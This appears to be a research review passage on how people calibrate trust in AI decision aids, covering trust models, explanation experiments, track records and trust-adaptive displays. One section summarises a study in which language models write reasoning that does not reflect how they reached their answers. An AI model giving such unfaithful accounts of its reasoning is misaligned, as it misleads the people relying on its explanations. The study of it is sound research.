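In models that infer trust from decisions, high self-confidence can easily look like distrust. Suppose people accept advice with probability *S*(*k*(*T* − *C*)), where *T* is their trust in the advice, *C* is their confidence in their own answer, and *k* is how sharply they respond to the difference. This is a simple version of Lee and Moray's finding that people use automation when they trust it more than themselves. Adding 0.1 to both *T* and *C* leaves the probability unchanged, so no number of decisions could separate *T* from *C*, however well the model predicts them.

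If a year of training makes an analyst more self-confident but leaves their trust in the fraud model unchanged, a system that infers trust only from their decisions would wrongly report a loss of trust. Any reassuring information it then gave about the model to restore that trust would be unnecessary.

OPTIMo's takeover equation includes a constant, *v*₀, for each person's tendency to intervene. It can account for fixed differences between people in self-confidence or habit, but not for changes in these during the work. In Xu's data, when participants repeated the same scenarios, their trust ratings changed but there was no clear difference in how often they took over. Takeovers were still informative about trust, since they tracked the ratings more closely than the drone's failures did.

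Habit creates the opposite error. An analyst who clicks "accept" on every warning without reading it would appear to have very high trust, even after the warnings got worse. Workload can have a similar effect when an overloaded analyst accepts more warnings because there is no time to check them. Akash and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that trust affects only whether people comply and workload affects only how fast they respond. The assumption makes the model easier to fit, but it would be wrong for that analyst.

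Extra measurements could separate these causes. An organisation could occasionally ask analysts how much they trust the AI and how confident they are in their own answer. Researchers could change the AI's reliability while keeping the task the same, then check whether the model's estimate of trust changes while its estimate of self-confidence stays the same. Li and colleagues' published procedure included no trust ratings, so their experiment cannot show whether the hidden states match what people would have reported.

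### One number for every task

Most of these models represent a person's trust in a system as a single level, so a success on one task raises trust on every task. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. They showed 32 people a robot succeeding or failing at two household tasks, such as picking up a bottle or moving to a door. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do other tasks. A separate part of the study used a simulated self-driving car.

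Trust carried over mostly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot on the observed task differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust on another task of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from their trust on a different kind of task. A general trust questionnaire also predicted trust much less well on unfamiliar kinds of task (correlations of 0.5 to 0.6) than on tasks much like those people had seen (0.93 to 0.94).

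Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task. People who saw the car succeed at a hard manoeuvre extended much of their trust to easier ones (a gap of 1.25 points), but those who saw it succeed at an easy manoeuvre extended less to harder ones (a gap of 2.43 points). Similarly, an analyst who sees the fraud model untangle a complicated chain of transfers may reasonably expect it to handle a simple card payment, but should not assume the reverse.

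Soh and colleagues model trust as a function of the task, *T*(*x*), instead of a single number. One version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that applies what it learns from one case to others according to how similar they are. The similarity between tasks *x* and *x*′ is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between them on a map that the model learns from descriptions such as "pick and place a glass cup". If a person saw the robot drop a cup, their predicted trust in it would fall sharply for handling a glass but barely change for crossing a room. A second version uses a neural network to learn the updating rule from data, without assuming that people update their trust by the rules of probability, and a third combines the two.

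These models predicted trust on new tasks and for new people better than earlier models with a single level of trust. But they need more data, and someone has to describe the tasks in a form the models can compare. Each participant saw only two demonstrations, so the experiment cannot show how trust on different tasks develops over months of work.

Predicting trust in another workplace is a harder test of a fitted model than predicting it on a new task in the same laboratory. Guo and Yang, Xu, and Li and colleagues each fitted and tested their models on people doing the same job with the same system, so the weights may depend on that job. A failure that loses a player a few points in a game might lose an analyst an hour of work and anger a customer, which could change how much trust it destroys. Xu also set OPTIMo's expected variation in trust by hand, to suit the fast pace of steering a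 drone. A bank would need to refit any of these models on data from its own analysts before relying on the predictions.

### Does a model have to be true to be useful?

A model that predicts a user's decisions may be enough for an interface, even if it doesn't describe the user's mind accurately. If the model correctly predicts that an analyst is about to accept a doubtful warning without checking it, the interface can ask them to look again, whether the cause is trust, habit or haste. By this standard, Li and colleagues' model succeeds if it predicts decisions, even if "trust" is the wrong name for its hidden states.

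Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, explicitly define trust as observed reliance and do not try to uncover what people think or feel. Their algorithm learns from past cases which answer is likely to earn the highest reward, then indicates whether to trust each human or AI opinion on the current case. On recorded data from three earlier sets of experiments, following its indications would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the participants earned. Real users might ignore the indications or follow them too readily, and Henrique and Santos leave the effect on live decisions to future research.

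Prediction is enough for deciding when to step in, but often not for deciding what to do. If an analyst accepts bad warnings because they overestimate the fraud model, showing them its recent track record may correct this. If they accept the same warnings because the queue has doubled, the track record adds to their reading, and a shorter queue would help more. A trust model that labels both cases "high trust" could predict every decision correctly and still lead to the wrong remedy.

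## Do explanations help people rely on AI at the right moments?

An explanation might help a person judge whether a system's latest answer is right, which they can't judge from their overall trust in the system. Suppose the fraud model flags a payment, and the explanation is that the receiving account is one day old. The analyst looks up the account, finds that it is six years old, and releases a payment they would otherwise have blocked.

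The same explanation could mislead an analyst who doesn't look up the account, because a specific reason sounds convincing whether or not it is true. Language models make this more likely because they can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If explanations increase people's acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, people rely on the AI more but get no better at telling which answers are right.

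### Why explanations first seemed to work

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much better than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With an AI that good, anything that makes people agree with it more often, even an uninformative explanation, will improve their results.

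Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. If two equally accurate judges choose between two answers, each is right in half of their disagreements, so switching to the AI's answer more often helps a person only if they pick the right cases. The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews this was usually a set of highlighted words, and for law questions a short written argument.

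On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementarity. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. People who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing only the answer and confidence score did on any task. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, but on book reviews the explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong.

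The researchers also tried giving both sides of the argument when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews it was less confident about, so doubting all 25 more would also lead people to reject a lot of good advice.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort, and that they weigh this effort, not always consciously, against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people estimated the calories in photographed meals, and the AI explained its answer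 by listing ingredients. To check the answer, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

The fraud analyst faces a similar choice. Suppose one warning in ten is wrong, and wrongly blocking a payment leads to 30 minutes of phone calls. If a check always finds the error, it saves three minutes per warning on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less than that. An explanation that cuts the check from five minutes to one makes checking the better choice. But if the model improves until only one warning in 50 is wrong, a check saves only 36 seconds on average, so even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

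Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations did not affect how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In hard ones, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand and when people were paid more for being right. People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

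*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A route through a maze is hard to find but easy to check, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Few decisions at work are as easy to check. If a model flags an account as fraudulent because it is one day old, an analyst can confirm the account's age, but the verdict may still be wrong because honest people open accounts too. If the model flags an invoice as a duplicate, however, the analyst can look up the earlier invoice and see whether the two match.

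The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If checking is possible but slow, an organisation can make it faster or give people more time. If the reasons cannot show whether the answer is right, more time to study them will not help much, and the person needs other evidence.

### Picture puzzles and law questions

Experiments with language models show that the effect of explanations depends a lot on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three with university students for *The Persuasion Paradox*, later revised and retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing shape in a grid from eight options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each.

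The students answered correctly 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. Adding the explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

Of the other two experiments, one used picture puzzles and the other used law school admission questions. Both compared displays, with 20 students seeing each display. Students answered ten items, and the AI was right on six. Some saw its answer with an explanation from a language model, while others saw it with the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one.

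| | Puzzles, explanation | Puzzles, probabilities | Law questions, explanation | Law questions, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Recovered when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Correct overall | 57.0% | 60.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students recovered from AI errors in 30 of 80 decisions with probabilities and 13 of 80 with explanations, but these are only small samples. The first version of the paper reported a clear difference in recovery between the displays (p < .001), but its test statistic for recovery was almost identical to the one for overall accuracy. The revised version reports p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Probabilities may well help people recover from errors on these puzzles, but the experiment does not establish that they do.

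The recovery rate also depends on whether students could find the right answer, not only on whether they resisted persuasion. Students working without AI solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who rejected a wrong AI answer would have chosen another wrong one. The probabilities showed which other answers the AI rated as likely, which could have helped students choose a replacement. An explanation of a single answer would not normally include this information.

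On the law questions, students who saw explanations did best, with 72.5% correct, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. Students who saw explanations written by human experts got 55.5% correct. The paper again gives the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, so the evidence is less certain for recovery than for accuracy.

A written argument about a written question is fairly easy to check against the text, while a description of shapes has to be matched to a picture, which would fit the verifiability account. The probabilities were also less useful on the law questions, because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes, since the two experiments differed in the AI model and the explanations as well as the task.

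Their result also differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, whose written arguments did no better than a confidence score on the same kind of question. One of the researchers wrote an argument of at most two sentences for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. One possible reason for the difference, which neither experiment tested, is that a language model explaining its own mistake leaves visible gaps that a careful human writer would cover up.

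The first version of Cohen and colleagues' paper also concluded that people's trust ratings are a poor guide to their performance. In the two comparison experiments, however, the display with the highest average trust rating also had the highest accuracy. That display showed probabilities for the puzzles and explanations for the law questions. The first experiment supports the conclusion better, because confidence rose there while accuracy did not.

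### How persuasive are explanations?

A neutral explanation may increase people's reliance on an AI more than a highly persuasive one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's prediction alone with the same prediction plus explanations of varying persuasiveness. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Reliance seemed to drop again with the explanations meant to be most persuasive, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy.

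In some experiments, explanations have no detectable effect on confidence either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups, and people reported relying on the AI about equally. They were more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high than when it was low, so stated certainty influenced them more than the explanations did.

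In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations increased agreement with the AI, but there was no clear sign that people got better at telling good advice from bad. This effect becomes harmful if the AI gets worse or if accepting wrong advice has especially serious consequences, because the explanations then encourage people to follow advice they should reject.

### Making people think first

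If people accept an AI's reasons without examining them, designers can add cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a system can delay the AI's explanation or ask for the person's own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these features in 2021. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results, the features reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

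Kokje's recent experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found a similar trade-off. It showed people the AI's advice only when they asked for it, or only when it contradicted their own decision. Delayed and selective advice reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored more of the correct advice.

In the 30 disagreements, a forcing function that made the trusting analyst behave like the cautious one would reduce the number of correct cases from 20 to 18. The bank could still benefit if wrong acceptances did much more harm than wrong rejections. The extra thought also takes time, so a forcing function is better reserved for large payments or for when the user seems to trust the model too much.

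Forcing functions and checkable explanations could also work together. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing functions as another way to change how much effort a decision takes, because people can no longer accept the AI's answer without effort. This gives people a reason to engage with an explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation informative if they can't check it.

### Does the explanation describe how the AI reached its answer?

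An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. Suppose the fraud model flags a payment mainly because of the customer's postcode, but the explanation attributes the flag to the age of the receiving account. The analyst confirms that the account is new and blocks the payment. Because the analyst does not know that the postcode mattered, they will not expect the model to make mistakes on other customers who live there.

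*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examined cases where a language model wrote out its reasoning before answering, made an error in it, and still reached the right answer. The recovery is faithful if the text corrects the error and unfaithful if it never does. In an unfaithful recovery, the text cannot be a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

The researchers changed the size of the error, how strongly the context suggested an error would occur, and how much evidence for the correct value appeared earlier in the text. Changes that made faithful recoveries more common made unfaithful ones less common, and vice versa. The two kinds of recovery may therefore come from different processes inside the model. Language models have changed a lot since 2024, so the experiments' rates may not apply to current ones. But the experiments show that a right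 answer is not good evidence that the written reasoning produced it.

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check a single answer. If a model writes a valid argument for its answer to a law question, the argument supports the answer regardless of how the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when a person uses explanations to predict where the system will fail, or when an investigator wants to know why it made a particular decision.

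An explanation tied more closely to how a model works may still not help users. Cohen and colleagues also tested heatmaps, made by covering small patches of a puzzle and recording how much the AI's score for its answer changed. These maps are based on the model's measured behaviour rather than on its own explanation. Yet students who saw them solved 55.0% of the puzzles, compared with 53.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. A heatmap can show students which shapes affected the AI's answer, but not whether the answer follows from those shapes.

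### Describing a system's limitations

An organisation can tell users in advance where the system is weak, instead of explaining each answer. Ventura and colleagues tested several ways of introducing their skin cancer AI. Some people saw no example predictions, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

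This warning affected calibration in people's ratings after each case, but the difference in trust ratings compared with the group that saw no examples was significant for only three of the six performance measures. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference. The set of 15 cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings matched performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction.

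People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is less surprising given that they did not find out which predictions were right. They could see the AI's scores and a map of the areas that influenced it, but without outcomes they could not learn whether those signals were dependable. The experiment also measured ratings rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether a warning about limitations would make someone reject a wrong prediction.

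### When a track record does better

A system's overall track record helps people set their general level of trust but, unlike its record on similar cases, is the same for every case. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of record in a study where 272 people used details such as age, education and job to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

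To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model to predict when the AI would be wrong. This model was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups through a series of questions. For each new person, the display gave the AI's accuracy for that person's group next to its overall accuracy, such as 82.5% and 80%.

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
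| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The published comparison of scores does not test whether these groups also did better than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Showing people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more often, but gave them no way to tell which predictions to follow.

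The more detailed figures helped people when accurate and misled them when inaccurate. The AI was wrong on eight cases, which the researchers chose so that the figure was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. The next table compares people's odds of following the AI (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it) with the odds for people who saw only its prediction.

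| | Confidence score | Accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 times the odds | 2.2 times the odds |
| AI wrong, figure low | 0.6 times the odds | 0.6 times the odds |
| AI wrong, figure high | 2.8 times the odds | 1.9 times the odds |

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), by the same team and one more author, uses this study to recommend how medical AI should present its reliability. The 2025 figures do not support its claim that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. In those cases, people who saw the record were more likely to follow the wrong advice than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference could be due to chance. People who saw confidence scores also did slightly better on average overall. The participants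 were members of the public predicting incomes, so the study offers only indirect evidence about doctors.

The study supports giving people a figure that varies from case to case. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between groups, so people apparently used the figures without feeling that they understood the AI better.

People can also examine similar cases themselves. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) built a display that used examples to explain the output of an AI that classifies heartbeats. Doctors could also edit the input heartbeat to see how the output changed. The fourteen doctors who used it were better able to connect the model's uncertainty with medically relevant features than when they used a display of which features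 mattered most. The display combines an explanation with a record, since the doctor sees both the similar cases and what they have in common.

The main weakness of a local record is that it may contain few similar cases. If the fraud model was right on all four past payments that resemble the current one, its local accuracy is 100%, but four cases are very little evidence. *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) proposes two measures for medical images, one based on the local data alone and one that adjusts it using a prior belief about reliability. In a simple version, the bank could count the model's overall accuracy of 90% as ten earlier cases, nine of them right. Adding the four successes gives 13 right out of 14, or 93%. A large gap between the raw and adjusted figures is a sign that there is little local evidence.

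With a record for each type of payment, the analyst in the earlier example would know to follow the AI on card payments and their own judgement on invoices, and would get 23 of the 30 disagreements right. The record could not show which one card payment the AI gets wrong, or which six invoices it gets right. An explanation could, if its reasons were quick to check and settled whether the AI was right.

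A record is therefore the better choice when errors occur mostly in recognisable kinds of case and the bank learns the outcomes of enough of those cases. When criminals adopt a new method, there are no similar past cases, and a record from older payments may be falsely reassuring. A reason that the analyst can check does not depend on past cases.

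## Can a system adapt its explanations to its user's trust?

A fraud model normally gives every analyst the same explanation. But an analyst who rejects most warnings may need a reason to accept a correct one, while an analyst who accepts nearly all of them may need a reason to doubt a false one. A trust-adaptive intervention changes the system's behaviour according to an estimate of the user's current trust, so these two analysts would be treated differently. Its designers have to decide how to estimate trust and what the system should do at each level.

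### A robot that chooses how much to show

In 2020, Akash and colleagues published one of the first complete designs. They wanted a system to show people enough information to catch its errors without slowing them down more than necessary. They tested it in a simulated mission, in which participants searched 15 buildings as fast as they could after a robot had scouted each one. Each building had a 50% chance of containing gunmen. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, but anyone who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds recovering from injury. A search in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was safe.

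The robot recommended light or heavy armour and was right 70% of the time, although participants did not know this figure. It had three levels of transparency. At the low level, it made its recommendation and reported whether it had detected gunmen. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had picked up, and the high level also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

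Following the robot blindly was a poor strategy. After it recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so a search in light armour took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 in heavy armour. A participant who had only the recommendation would have done best to wear heavy armour every time. The robot could save time only by showing participants enough information to judge for themselves which buildings were safe.

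The design is a partially observable Markov decision process, so the robot chooses its actions from estimates of the person's hidden states.

| Part of the model | In the search mission |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Influences on those states | The robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right, and the transparency level |
| Action the system controls | The transparency level |
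| Observations | Whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to decide |
| Reward | Penalties for the seconds lost to each search and each decision |

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people, who each completed one mission at every transparency level. In the fitted model, a new user has an 87% chance of high trust and a 69% chance of high workload. Users are more likely to decide in under about 1.2 seconds when their workload is low, and to take longer when it is high.

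### Updating the estimate

The system revises its estimate of trust after every decision. Suppose a fraud model of this kind currently puts the probability that an analyst's trust is high at 0.70. From earlier data, high trust has a 90% chance of staying high until the next payment, and low trust has a 10% chance of becoming high. Before the analyst responds to the next warning, the system therefore predicts high trust with probability

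0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

The analyst then rejects the warning. If users disagree 5% of the time when their trust is high and 50% of the time when it is low, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

(0.66 × 0.05) / (0.66 × 0.05 + 0.34 × 0.50) = 0.033 / 0.203 = 0.16

If the analyst had accepted the warning, the estimate would have risen to 0.79. Disagreement changes the estimate much more because people with high trust rarely disagree.

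The system uses this estimate to choose the next display. Suppose a detailed display takes 20 seconds to read and, by preventing mistakes, saves an average of 40 seconds when trust is high and 10 seconds when trust is low. The display is worth showing at an estimate of 0.66, where the expected saving is 0.66 × 40 + 0.34 × 10 = 29.8 seconds, but not at 0.16, where the saving is 14.8 seconds, less than the reading time. The robot's calculation also included workload and the effect of each display on later buildings, with each later building counting 6.25% less than the one before.

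In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the robot's advice 97.87% of the time, and people with low trust rejected it 99.71% of the time, so a single disagreement would cut the estimated probability of high trust from 0.66 to 0.04. The estimate then reflects little more than whether the person agreed last time, which makes distrust hard to separate from good judgement. Someone who saw a gunman in a thermal image and rejected the robot's advice to wear light armour would count as having low trust, even if their opinion of the robot had not changed. This may explain why, in three of the model's four situations, thermal images were the display most likely to move people from high trust to low.

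### Adaptive and fixed displays compared

A single weight sets the balance between good armour choices and quick decisions. When both count equally, the system minimises total time, never shows the thermal images and mostly uses the sensor bar. With 91% or 95% of the weight on good choices, it shows the images when it estimates that trust is very likely to be high. Liebherr and colleagues suggested the reverse, that a system could explain less as trust grows.

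Akash and colleagues tested these policies on 100 people in one study and 97 in another. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best choices, while low and medium transparency led to faster decisions. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency in both decision quality and speed. The policy with a weight of 91% led to better but slower choices than fixed medium transparency.

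An organisation could therefore use the weight to pick a compromise between speed and accuracy. But the results do not show that estimating trust made the compromise better. A robot that showed the thermal images for randomly chosen buildings would probably also fall between the extremes, but neither study tested one. The model also came from missions with a fixed display, so it did not account for how people react when the display changes from one building to the next.

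### Different explanations at low and high trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason measured trust more directly by asking participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 questions. For each question, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer and learned the correct one before rating their trust.

Laypeople with university degrees chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. Working alone, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its accuracy. One version had confidence scores that matched its accuracy of 71%. Another version, which only the laypeople saw, was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

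The ratings did predict what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures, like most of the results below, cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested interventions at both extremes of trust, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group. When trust was below 5, the AI added a supporting explanation, a few sentences arguing for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave reasons its answer might be wrong. For example, after diagnosing a boy with acute laryngitis, the AI added that pain in his right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis instead. They also tried 10-second delays with no extra information.

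| Trust | What the AI did | Effect compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting explanation | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%; accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Counter-explanation | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%; accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Below 5 | "AI is thinking" message before the answer | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | Forced pause after the answer | Less inappropriate reliance and higher accuracy |

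The ranges cover the different tasks and AI versions, and most of the improvements from explanations were statistically significant. The researchers tested the delays only on laypeople using the well-calibrated AI.

Always giving everyone the same kind of explanation worked less well, which fits the mixed results of earlier experiments. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see explanations on every question encounter many misleading ones and stop believing explanations.

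Two features of the experiment make it hard to say why the supporting explanations worked. Participants who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so the wait may explain part of the benefit. The simulated AI also had no reasoning of its own, and the explanations came from a different AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote an argument for every possible answer. GPT-4o could probably answer many of the questions correctly, and a true answer is usually easier to argue for than a false one, so its arguments may have given people new evidence about which answer was right.

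### The language-model test

A further experiment avoided the second problem by using a real language model, the small LLaMA-3.1-8B from 2024, to answer the science questions. The model answered each question ten times. Its most common answer became its advice, and the share of attempts that reached this answer became its confidence score. When the user's trust was low, the system showed the reasoning from an attempt that supported the advice, and when trust was high, it showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one.

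| | No intervention | Trust-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Producing counter-explanations this way has the advantage that users see doubts only when the model's ten attempts give conflicting answers, because otherwise the system has no opposing argument to show. The GPT-4o prompts, by contrast, asked for doubts about every answer, however certain it was.

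Each group had only 30 people. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the whole session and no significance test for this comparison. The gain of 9.4 percentage points applies only to moments of low or high trust, so the gain over all 30 questions must have been smaller unless people also improved at other times.

### Who is in the low-trust group?

Comparing only low-trust moments can bias these results. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but an explanation can change how much someone later trusts the AI, and so whose decisions count as low-trust.

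Suppose there are two kinds of sceptic. When their trust is low and the AI is right, mild sceptics accept its answer 50% of the time and firm sceptics accept it 20% of the time. In this example, explanations affect only how long mild sceptics keep reporting low trust, not anyone's decisions.

| | Decisions by mild sceptics | Decisions by firm sceptics | Under-reliance at low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
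| No explanations | 100 | 100 | 65% |
| Explanations restore mild sceptics' trust sooner | 50 | 100 | 70% |
| Explanations keep mild sceptics' trust low for longer | 200 | 100 | 60% |

A useless explanation would look harmful in the second row and helpful in the third, so the bias could hide a real benefit or create a false one.

Srinivasan and Thomason recognised a related problem. People with persistently low trust contribute more decisions to the low-trust results than others do. Their significance tests allowed for repeated decisions by the same person, but not for changes in who reports low trust. They saw similar trends when they averaged the results person by person, but most conditions then had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to measure under-reliance or over-reliance.

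Two comparisons would avoid the bias. One uses only each person's first low-trust decision. The AI has behaved identically in both groups until then, so the intervention cannot have influenced who is included. The other uses every decision, at every level of trust. In the experiment that combined both kinds of explanation, the combined version had the highest accuracy across all decisions, both for laypeople and for doctors. This is the best evidence that the method works, although the paper does not report whether the overall difference was statistically significant.

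A future study could also randomly decide, at every low-trust moment, whether to show the explanation. This would separate the immediate effect of an explanation from differences in who tends to see it. Random assignment matters for any intervention of this sort. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for trust calibration, the experimenter chose when to prompt users, so the results do not isolate the effect of the prompts.

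### Estimating trust without asking

All of these interventions relied on the user's own ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They prepared five methods using 45 sessions and tested them on another 30. Two of the methods are smoothing rules.

| Estimate based on | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
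| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Smoothed record of the AI's results | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| Same, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

The F1 score combines the share of a method's flags that are correct with the share of relevant moments it finds. If 20 moments out of 100 are low-trust, a method that flags 20 moments and is right about 10 of them scores 0.5. None of the five methods scored higher. A system using a method like the one in this example would miss half the people who needed a supporting explanation and give explanations to just as many people who didn't need one. Some of those people might already trust the AI too much, and an argument for its answer could make that worse.

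Asking people to rate their trust did not seem to change how they behaved. In a separate check, final accuracy was 61.9% among people who gave ratings and 60.2% among people who did not. A system would interrupt work less if it asked for ratings only occasionally and used the Beta model to estimate trust between them, but none of these experiments tested an intervention based on estimated trust.

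Participants in the experiments also saw the right answer after every question. Without that feedback, an analyst would update their trust on other grounds, such as whether the model's answers matched their own.

### Warnings based on behaviour

A system may not need an exact estimate of trust if it can recognise a poor choice. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, defined over-trust as believing that the AI is better at a task than you are when it is worse. If a person hands the AI a task they would do better themselves, their system counts this as a sign of over-trust.

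In their experiment, people flew a simulated drone along a road and inspected it for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began, and 50% afterwards. An indicator on the screen showed this drop throughout. If someone chose automatic inspection during the storm, and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, the system warned them.

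Four groups each received a different warning: a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no warning.

| During the storm | No warning | Written warning | Other warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of manual inspections | 22% | 63% | 37–42% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.52–0.61 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% | 62–65% |

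Sensitivity measures how well people's reports separated damaged roads from sound ones, where 0 is no better than chance. The written warning clearly increased manual inspections and sensitivity compared with no warning. Differences in accuracy between the five groups could be due to chance.

People who received no warnings barely changed their behaviour when the storm began, despite the indicator, the darkened screen and the sound of thunder. An indicator that is always visible may be easy to ignore, whereas a warning that appears just after a choice is clearly about that choice. The experiment was short, though, and people might have learned to use the indicator if they had had more time.

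The written warning also came close to telling people what to do. Okamura and Yamada did not measure trust, so people may have stopped using the automatic inspection because they now doubted it or because the message advised against it. Once the warnings stop, only people who have changed their minds about the AI will keep checking.

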